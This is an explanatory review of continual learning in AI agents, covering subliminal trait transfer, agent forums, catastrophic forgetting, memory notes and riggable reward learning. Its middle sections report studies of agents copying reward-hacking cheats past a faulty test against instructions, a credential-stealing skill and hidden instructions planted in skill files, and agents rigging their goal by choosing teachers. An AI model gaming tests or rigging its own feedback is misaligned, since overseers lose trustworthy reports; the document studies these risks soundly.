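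On simple questions, AI labels can match human ones almost perfectly, so an owner who needs many such labels has little reason to pay people for them. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, asked a human annotator and a panel of seven language models to check 340 short answers for a preference for owls. All of them used the same written criteria, and none knew which model had produced each answer. The panel's majority verdict matched the annotator's on all but one answer.

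Spotting a preference for owls is an easy task, though, and only one person took part. On harder tasks, the choice of teacher can matter a great deal, as it did when HILA consulted PhD students instead of GPT-4o.

### Lessons that agents write for one another

An agent can also learn by reading what other agents have written, without asking anyone. This began to happen in public in early 2026. People running personal agents on OpenClaw, an open agent framework, let them join Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, as well as several smaller sites.

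For *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) watched these sites for a month. They downloaded Moltbook's counts of registered agents (167,963), posts (23,980) and comments (232,813). They also read posts there and on other sites every day, kept logs and sorted what they saw into themes. They took part in the sites too, by running their own agents.

The agents shared practical lessons. One posted a way of testing software written for AI systems, whose output varies from run to run. Another posted a routine for turning emails into a podcast and received suggestions for improving it. When an agent found that a shared skill file could be used to plant hidden instructions, it published a warning, and within 24 hours another agent had posted a tool for checking such files. Agents also discussed when to wake their owners. They settled on waking them at once for anything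 involving money, safety or irreversible consequences, and leaving the rest until morning.

Attackers also used the same channel. One shared skill looked like a weather tool but stole passwords and other credentials. An agent that installed every popular skill would have learned that one too.

The posts don't show how much the agents learned, because an agent may reply thoughtfully to a lesson and never store it. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether any agent did its job better after reading a post, and they describe their work as a source of research questions rather than findings.

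It is also unclear who wrote the posts. People could post through accounts meant for agents, and some widely shared screenshots came from human-run accounts promoting products. There was at most one post for every seven registered agents, so many of the agents were probably inactive.

Agents can also behave alike without having learned from each other. Many agents organised their memories the same way, with a long-term file, daily logs and separate skill files, but OpenClaw supplies that arrangement by default. Their discussions may have followed patterns from human forums in their training data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give a lesson to some agents and not others, then compare what they did next.

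### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from training data that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and trained a student on 10,000 of the lists. The student was a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction about the animal.

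They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. With the model's usual system prompt (the standing text at the start of each conversation), students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers, compared with 8.9% for the model before training.

In the original experiments, a trait passed on only if teacher and student shared a base model or behaved very similarly. A simplified calculation shows why a shared base helps. Let $\delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the base model's, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on number lists respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\delta$. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, the first step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by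 $\eta J^T J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

$$\delta^T(\eta J^T J\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher or, at worst, neither towards nor away from it. Since $\delta$ also contains whatever produced the teacher's preference for wolves, the student can pick up some of that preference by training on the numbers. A student built on a different base responds differently to changes in its weights, so the guarantee no longer holds.

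A shared base helps a student pick up its teacher's preference but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number lists and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student whose teacher lacked the preference. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

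Using a different base model for the student gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's full next-word probabilities instead of its finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of LoRA, an efficient training method that adds a small set of new weights to a frozen model. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights and mostly vanished when they changed the system prompt. But Tang and colleagues found it in a small model after training all its weights.

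Filtering doesn't reliably stop traits from passing to the student. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on a teacher's faithful rewordings of other text, and two of the five traits tested passed on strongly. A judge can also transmit a trait without writing anything. Magistrali and colleagues had a neutral student write number lists and a judge with a favourite animal choose between them. Training on those choices shifted the student towards the judge's animal, and in some cases a second round shifted it further. Their judge was artificial, because they scored each list by how much more likely it became when the judge was told to love the animal. An ordinary judge would also consider which answer is better, which would dilute the trait's influence on its choices.

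Traits can also pass through several generations of models. Vo and colleagues trained chains of models, each model on number lists from the one before. All of the first teachers' answers mentioned owls, as did 55.6% of answers after one step and 21.1% after ten. Without the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait, so a behavioural test run without that prompt would have missed it. The figures come from three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because most of the teacher's output passed the filter.

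Most of this research tests whether a student model picks up its teacher's liking for an animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that such tests can't distinguish acquiring the preference from merely becoming more likely to mention the animal. All the experiments also change the student's weights. An agent whose weights are frozen can't pick up a trait this way, although it can still copy what it reads.

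### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of copying in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The agents were instructed not to use any trick to get past the tests, and to stop and report a task they couldn't complete.

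Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each other's code, labelled accepted if it had passed the visible tests and rejected if it hadn't. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats for three models:

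| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is far above the 7% for agents working alone because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave single agents the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

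Rejecting cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission and a working method, so a rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. If so, deleting rejected cheats from the record should help more than labelling them as rejected, but Vaid didn't test this.

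Warnings worked better before the cheat was labeled as accepted. A chat message from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, so the notes passed on little of the habit. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

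The rates would probably be lower if the tasks had offered an honest way to pass and Vaid hadn't planted the first cheat in most of them. The model also makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

No company's models are necessarily immune to copying other agents' cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents code from a model that had learned to cheat during training. When shown ten examples, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick that spread more easily in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 copied it in under 1%. GPT-5.5 copied it more often after its own attempts had failed.

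Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing solutions from the previous one. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and $u_0$ its chance of passing when none is. While cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of passing solutions by about

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Suppose agents see five examples and have a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If they pass 80% of tasks honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6, and cheating dies out. If they pass only 25%, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and cheating doubles at each step, because less honest work dilutes it. Teams that share lessons are therefore most at risk on hard tasks, which is where they most need the lessons. In some of the chains on hard tasks, the comments defending the cheat also became more persuasive as agents passed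 the cheat along.

### Anchoring a loop of agents

Taking labels from other agents is most dangerous when the agents label for one another and nothing outside the group corrects them. Their agreement doesn't help much if they share the same errors, as in the self-play experiments of Pu and colleagues.

A simple model shows how much an outside check can do. Suppose the agents share a store of lessons, and wrong lessons equal to 2% of the store creep in each round. Without a check, about 20% of the store is wrong after ten rounds. Now suppose that a check finds and corrects a share $c$ of the wrong lessons at the end of each round. If $a$ is the share of new errors, the total settles at

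$$e = \frac{a(1-c)}{c}$$

If a person reviews a random fifth of the store each round and catches every error in it, the share of wrong lessons levels off at 8%. If the person reviews only a tenth, it reaches 18%. Occasional human labels can therefore limit errors even when agents supply nearly all the labels. Similarly, Vo and colleagues cite work showing that mixing real data with model-written data in training can prevent model collapse, in which models trained on each other's output gradually get worse.

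The ceiling applies only to errors that the check can detect. For other errors, $c$ is 0 and they keep accumulating. Vaid's agents had an outside check, but it was a faulty test that cheats passed and correct code failed. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, which agents can't write their code to fit. Hu and colleagues found that separate AI reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest solutions.

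Outcomes in the world are harder to fake than results on a test the agents can see. If an accounting agent learns a wrong tax rule from another agent, the tax office may eventually reject the return, however many agents agreed on the rule. But that could take a year, and many mistakes never produce a complaint. Human labels are most useful for mistakes that nobody complains about and for questions of preference, which no test can settle. The person should pick cases to review at random, because agents that choose the cases themselves will leave out the mistakes they all share.

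## Adding a new skill without losing older ones

After an agent has collected an answer and decided to believe it, the agent has to store it. It can save the answer as a note, which leaves its weights unchanged, or train its weights on the answer. Training may cause catastrophic forgetting, where the agent gets worse at things it could already do, because a neural network keeps all its skills in the same weights.

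### How training erases older skills

Training changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on the current example. The calculation doesn't include examples from last month, so training can change a weight that an older skill depends on.

A network with two weights can show this. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), using $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$. Now it has to learn to output 3 for the input (1, 1). Its output for that input is 1, which is 2 too low. Both weights affect this output equally, so training raises each of them by 1, to $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The network now gets the new case right, but its output for the old one has changed from 1 to 2. Weights of 1 and 2 would have handled both cases, but training on the new example alone doesn't favor them over other weights that add up to 3.

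*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reviews the main remedies. All of them would lead this small network to the right weights.

With replay, the learner keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones. Once (1, 0) is back in the training data, only the weights 1 and 2 give no error. But the greeting robot would have to keep photographs of earlier guests, and some guests might object to that. Storage also limits how many old examples the learner can keep. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, replay methods kept 2,000 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-100. Some systems generate imitations of old examples instead of storing the originals.

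A second remedy is to penalize changes to the weights that matter to older skills. The old case depends on $w_1$, not $w_2$, so training leaves $w_1$ unchanged and raises $w_2$ to 2. A related method permits only changes that don't affect the outputs for old inputs. Neither method needs old data, but each new skill leaves the network less freedom to learn the next.

The learner can also give each skill its own module, a part of the network that later training can't change. Here it would freeze $w_1$ and train only $w_2$. Several such methods have almost eliminated forgetting, but the learner has to know which module to use. Although a researcher can tell it in a laboratory test, a learner in a hotel lobby has to work this out from the guest's face.

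### Why learning in stages requires novelty detection

A network can lose as much accuracy by choosing the wrong module as by forgetting. Kim and colleagues tested a network that learned the 100 kinds of picture in CIFAR-100 in ten batches of ten, which they call tasks. The network used HAT, a method that protects the weights each earlier task depends on. It classified 84.0% of the pictures correctly when it was given each picture's task, but only 41.1% when it wasn't. It had kept most of what it had learned, but often failed to identify which part applied to a picture.

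Kim and colleagues split the problem into two factors:

$$P(\text{class}) = P(\text{task}) \times P(\text{class} \mid \text{task})$$

Suppose the greeting robot learned one group of faces on Monday and another, including David's, on Tuesday. When David walks in, the robot gives a probability of 0.8 that he belongs to Tuesday's group and, if he does, a probability of 0.95 that he is David. The overall probability it gives that he is David is therefore 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Even if the robot could tell Tuesday's guests apart perfectly, this would rise only to 0.8.

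The 0.8 depends on how well the robot can tell that David is *not* one of Monday's guests. Kim and colleagues show that a learner can get the task probability by giving each task its own novelty detector and dividing each detector's score by the total. If Tuesday's detector gives David a 0.8 chance of belonging to its group and Monday's gives him 0.2, the probability for Tuesday is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If Monday's detector is bad at spotting strangers and also gives him 0.8, the probability for Tuesday falls to 0.5. The chance of recognising him then drops to 0.475, even though Tuesday's training hasn't changed.

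Kim and colleagues prove this for cross-entropy, the usual training error for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors in the example, 0.22 for the task and 0.05 for the face, add up to 0.27. If both errors are small, the total is small too. The researchers also prove the converse, that any classifier with a small total error contains a way of identifying the task and a novelty detector for each task, with errors no larger than that total. Learning classes one after another therefore requires good novelty detection, even if the designer never built a detector. The proof applies to the finished classifier and gives no method for training one.

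To test the idea, the researchers kept HAT's protection against forgetting but trained each task with CSI, a method designed to spot unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy without a hint about which task a picture belonged to rose from 41.1% to 63.3%, compared with 53.7% for the best replay method. CSI also raised accuracy with the hint, from 84.0% to 92.0%, but this explains only a small part of the gain without it. Of the pictures the network could name with the hint, it could name 49% without the hint before CSI and 69% after. Even with CSI, accuracy was almost 29 points lower when the network had to work out the task itself.

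The greeting robot depends even more on novelty detection, because it learns one guest at a time. Each task has a single class, so the second factor is always 1, and the robot's accuracy depends entirely on whether it can tell each known guest from everybody else.

Liu (2023) concludes in *Unifying Continual Learning, OOD Detection & Open World Learning* that a learner has to prepare for classes it hasn't met yet. If a robot knows only John and Maria, and John has a beard, it can tell them apart by the beard. But if it learned nothing else about John, it would mistake the next bearded guest for him. Liu therefore questions whether agents that keep learning should follow the usual preference for the simplest adequate model.

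Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that a standard novelty detector is not the best tool for identifying the task, because it ignores any examples the learner has kept and what the learner knows about its other tasks.

### Self-distillation

Language models also forget older skills when they learn new ones. The standard way to teach a model from an expert's answers is to fine-tune it to reproduce them word for word, as HILA did with its 2,000 expert solutions. If the expert's wording is very different from what the model would write, training has to change the model a lot.

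Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, let the model learn from its own attempts instead:

1. The model receives a task and writes an answer.
2. A second copy of the model receives the same task along with an expert's answer to it.
3. For each word of the first model's answer, the informed copy calculates how likely it would have been to write that word or any other at that point.
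4. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards those of the informed copy.

The informed copy is given the right answer but still writes much like the model, so the model can learn the skill with smaller changes. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when shown an expert's answer. The informed copy's word choices differed from the original model's about half as much as a fine-tuned model's did (0.68 against 1.26, where 0 means identical).

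Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three skills, each in a separate run. They also tested its older abilities on six standard benchmarks, where it had averaged 65.5 before training.

| New skill | Score before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older abilities after fine-tuning | Older abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
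| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than fine-tuning did and damaged older skills much less, but one loss was much larger than the average suggests. After the model learned to answer science questions, its score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation and to 35.3 with fine-tuning. People direct an agent by giving it instructions, so the drop with self-distillation should matter more to the agent's owner than the one-point fall in the average.

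In another experiment, the model learned all three skills in a row. With fine-tuning, it began to lose each skill as soon as it started on the next, but it kept them with self-distillation. Three skills are very few compared with what an agent might learn in a year at work, and Shenfeld and colleagues say some forgetting remains.

The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that can make good use of an example. A model with 3 billion parameters did worse with the method than with fine-tuning, but one with 7 billion did 4 points better, and one with 14 billion did 7 points better.

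The model can also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach. It sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when it had no text, because the informed copy it learned from had one. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by leaving the first few words of each answer out of the training.

An agent that learns from its co-workers would have the most trouble meeting the requirement for expert answers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from mistaken answers or ordinary conversations to future work. If a bookkeeper's worked example is wrong, the informed copy will probably be wrong too.

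### Models that write their own training material

SEAL, the self-editing system mentioned earlier, writes its own training material, whereas self-distillation uses material from an expert. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) compares SEAL to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam.

SEAL reads a passage and writes a self-edit, a list of statements that follow from the passage. It trains on the passage and these statements, then answers questions without seeing the passage. To teach it to write better self-edits, Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and they tried each self-edit on a separate copy of the model. They then trained the model to write more like the self-edit that led to the best answers for each passage.

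They then tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or with 200 learned together:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Plus its own statements, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Plus statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Plus SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

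The model learned almost nothing from training on the passage alone, so the form of a lesson matters a great deal. SEAL's self-edits worked slightly better than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, but SEAL still answered fewer than half of the questions about text it had just been trained on. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could understand when they were in its context, so an agent that kept the passage and looked it up would probably have done much better.

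Zweiger and colleagues also had a small model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles, such as how fast to learn and whether to practise on rotated copies. After training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20%. They tested only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight.

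As SEAL learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. The reward depended only on the new passage, so training didn't favour self-edits that protected older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising self-edits that damage that knowledge.

SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to try out each self-edit during training, and it needs questions with known answers for each passage, which a working agent would rarely have. SEAL's researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view, but it would then be marking its own work. SEAL also has less control over its learning than its name suggests. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model chooses the training data and settings, but the procedure that changes the weights is fixed. The researchers also choose the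 passages.

### Storing lessons outside the model

The banking experiment described earlier is one of the clearest tests of learning with a frozen model. Tablan and colleagues had an interest in a good result because they work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They have released their test software and data, so others can check the result.

In each of the 97 tasks, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and then make the right changes to a database. The agents without memory could search the same documents, so any gain came from the stored lessons. The store began empty. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks once per round for four rounds.

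The agent could search its notes during a conversation but could save new ones only after the conversation had ended and the feedback had arrived. This stopped it from recording a confident mistake as a lesson. After a success, it recorded the action that had worked. If it knew only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but not guess at the right answer. If it received the correct sequence of actions, it wrote a rule for when to take them, and the software rejected the note until it contained the exact names and amounts.

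The table gives the success rate over all four rounds. The hold rate is the probability that an agent passed a task it had also passed in the previous round.

| Agent | Success rate | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3% | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, shown corrections | 17.0% | 0.65 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 0.65 |
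| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown corrections | 39.7% | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 0.78 |

Corrections mainly helped Mistral with tasks it could not solve before. Without memory, it never solved 84 of the 97 tasks. It solved 22 of those 84 at least once when it received corrections, but only five when it received just a verdict after each task. This makes sense, because an agent that knows only that it failed still has to find the right answer by itself.

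An agent without memory can have a high hold rate simply because some tasks are easy. If it passes one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its hold rate is (0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82. A fair test therefore compares an agent with the same model without memory. Sonnet's rise from 0.70 to 0.83 is probably real. Mistral's hold rate was hardly higher with corrections than without memory, though with corrections it was also passing harder tasks. When it failed a task it had passed before, its notes were still in the store, but it may not have found the right one or may have applied it wrongly.

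Notes can also interfere with older skills. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral had solved without memory, it solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections. Tablan and colleagues think these losses are small enough to be due to chance, but they accept that an agent can wrongly apply a general rule to a situation that only looks similar. When two such situations needed different actions, the researchers had the agent combine the rules into a single note on how to tell the situations apart.

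### What the transfer between models shows

Because the notes are in plain language, one model can read another's. Tablan and colleagues froze the stores of notes that Sonnet and Mistral had written and gave each model the other's. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own. Mistral was much weaker on these tasks, but Sonnet still gained from its notes because Mistral had solved a few tasks that Sonnet couldn't.

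Sonnet had solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, while Mistral had solved only seven that Sonnet never solved alone. When Mistral read Sonnet's notes, its success rate on the 49 tasks rose from zero to about 31%. Sonnet's success rate on the other seven rose from zero to about 32% when it read Mistral's notes, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from so few tasks.

Tablan and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the notes contain general knowledge rather than stored answers. This evidence is weak because both models worked on the same 97 tasks and the notes from corrections copied the correct actions exactly, so stored answers would have helped the second model too.

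The first round is a better test because, by the time an agent reached the later tasks, its store already held lessons from most of the others. If the lessons were general, the agent should have begun to outperform the agents without memory. Mistral with corrections passed nine tasks in the first round, compared with six without memory, and Sonnet passed 26, compared with 22. Tablan and colleagues think the gains were this small because each task depends on its own rule.

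The feedback was also perfect, which is rare at work. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but they leave this noise outside the paper's scope. They say other parts of Spark deal with it by giving trusted notes more weight and automatically tidying the store, but they don't test how well this works.

Wrong feedback could do lasting damage in this design. The agent was instructed never to contradict or weaken a rule marked as verified, except to merge it with a similar one. This keeps a confused agent from undoing correct rules, but it would also preserve a wrong rule that came from a bookkeeper's mistake. Each condition was run only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

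### Weights or notes

The two kinds of storage have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Weights | Notes in external memory |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Training for each update, then fresh tests | Little to write, but the agent has to search and read them on every task |
| Reach | Every answer, including unrelated ones | Only tasks where the agent finds the note |
| Inspection | People can test the effects but can't read the lesson | People can read each note |
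| Reversal | Restore an earlier copy, which also removes later lessons | Delete the note and anything derived from it |

A change to a model's weights can affect many of its answers, which can be an advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It then answered 98% of indirect questions correctly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. A model given the right article scored 100%. On direct questions, where every detail had to be right, the self-distilled model scored 89% and the model with the article scored 91%. Supplying the article therefore worked slightly better, but an agent that had to search for it would sometimes fail to find it, while knowledge in the weights needs no search.

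Notes are easier to inspect only while there are few enough to read. In under a year, Vigil, the support agent at ByteDance, collected enough entries that reading them all would take a person about 757 hours at ten seconds each. A person also can't foresee all of a note's effects by reading it, because a lesson that helps in one case may make the agent less safe in another.

Deleting a note may not remove the lesson either. Spark merges new notes into existing entries when they repeat them, and writes further notes by generalising from groups of related ones. If the first note was wrong, somebody has to find everything that came from it. When lessons are stored in a model's weights, an engineer can put each one in a small add-on that can be removed separately. SEAL trains add-ons of this kind. But an agent with many add-ons has to know which one to use, the problem Kim and colleagues identified.

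Many agents will probably need both notes and training. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes some abilities as learned in training and others as supplied from outside by memory and tools, and discusses improving the two together. A supplier's tax status belongs in a note, because it may change and somebody may need to correct it. Judging the tone of a complaint is hard to put into a rule, so it is better suited to training. An agent could also keep a lesson as a note until it has proved correct many times, and only then train on it, because training is harder to undo.

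### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that reinforcement learning agents should never stop learning if they still receive a trustworthy reward after release and work in a world too complex for them to master. The agent's own actions and outside events change that world. Its owner's goals may shift, and it will meet things that were not in its training. If no fixed way of behaving stays best, an agent that stops learning performs worse than it could have. The three researchers accept that some agents can stop, such as a program that has solved checkers and has nothing left to learn.

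Behdin and colleagues give two commercial examples. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and is retrained on users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft used similar learning to match drivers with passengers and earned over $30 million more a year. Behdin and colleagues don't compare Cursor's system with the same model trained once on users' reactions and then frozen, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from continuing to learn.

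The main objection to updating an agent after release is that people can test a fixed agent thoroughly beforehand and learn its failures and limits, but each update makes those results less reliable. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed agent isn't safe either, because the world changes around it until it fails or someone steps in. They recommend monitoring the agent continuously and keeping an older version ready to take over. Lyft alternated between its old and new systems in real use before adopting the new one everywhere.

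The reply shows that one round of testing isn't enough, but it doesn't show that an agent that keeps changing is safer. Frequent updates leave little time for tests. If a full set of safety tests takes a day and the agent updates every two hours, it will have changed 12 times before the results arrive. Small risks also add up. At that rate, the agent goes through 100 updates in just over eight days. If each update has an independent 1% chance of causing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in those 100 updates is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

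The agent could catch some of the damage by repeating a fixed set of old tasks after each update and rejecting the update if its score fell. The test has to be large enough to detect the loss. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 65%, the score will typically vary by about 5 points by chance, so the test would often miss a drop like the 7.5 points that self-distillation caused in the model's instruction-following. With 2,000 questions, the chance variation is about 1 point.

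A new note also needs testing, but this is quicker because the agent only has to repeat the tasks for which it would retrieve that note. A change to the weights could affect any task, so it needs the full set of tests, and there is more reason to have a person approve it first.

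## When the agent can influence what it is taught

An agent that wants correct answers has a strong incentive to choose accurate teachers. That incentive changes when the answers determine the agent's goal. For example, if one manager wants a support assistant to close tickets quickly and another wants it to solve customers' problems, the assistant can choose its own goal by choosing which manager to ask.

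*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes when a learner can influence what it is taught and what it would do with that influence. The agent in the paper learns its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so defines what the agent is trying to achieve. Engineers usually have a system learn this rule before pursuing it. An agent that learns on the job does both at once, so it can gain by changing the feedback it gets.

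### A child who asks for career advice

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child learns nothing from the answer and can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother gives a reward of 10 instead of 1.

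Let $h$ be a history, meaning everything the agent does and observes, and let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. The average reward function after $h$ is

$$e(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

A process is unriggable if the expected value of $e(h)$ is the same whatever the agent does. In symbols, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

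has to be equal for every policy $\pi$ (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), and this has to hold from every point partway through as well. If the agent can shift the sum by its choice of actions, the process is riggable.

Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. Let $\mu$ stand for a possible world, such as one in which both parents favour banking. A process is uninfluenceable if each world fixes the probability of each goal, and the agent's experience only helps it work out which world it is in:

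$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child's way of learning can meet either condition or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it could be on either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
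| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child can't make banking more likely by choosing which parent to ask, but the choice still matters. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Hearing "banker" from the mother makes the child certain of banking without ruling out this world, so if the right goal were a fact about the world, it would have to be banking here. By the same reasoning, hearing "doctor" from the father means it would have to be medicine. It can't be both, so the right goal can't be a fact about the world that the child merely discovers.

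### What a riggable learner does

Suppose now that asking the mother takes a point off the child's score. The child who expects "banker" from her and "doctor" from the father still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking her lowers the score under either goal, from 10 to 9 for a banker and from 1 to 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss on every goal it might learn, and that any riggable process would lead to such a loss if its reward functions were suitably swapped for others.

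They then trained simple agents on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps an even mixture of the two goals. As a benchmark, they stipulated that the mother's answer is correct. They compared the standard agent, which adopts the first answer it hears, with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked.

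| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | True score | True score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
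| They agree, on one career or the other | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent wastes 0.4 walking over to hear an answer it could already predict, because only an answer it has heard counts. In the second, it knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope, so it avoids both. Its goal is still an even mixture, so it values the money at half of 10, subtracts 0.1 for the step, and believes it has earned 4.9. By the mother's standard, it has earned nothing and lost 0.1 for the step.

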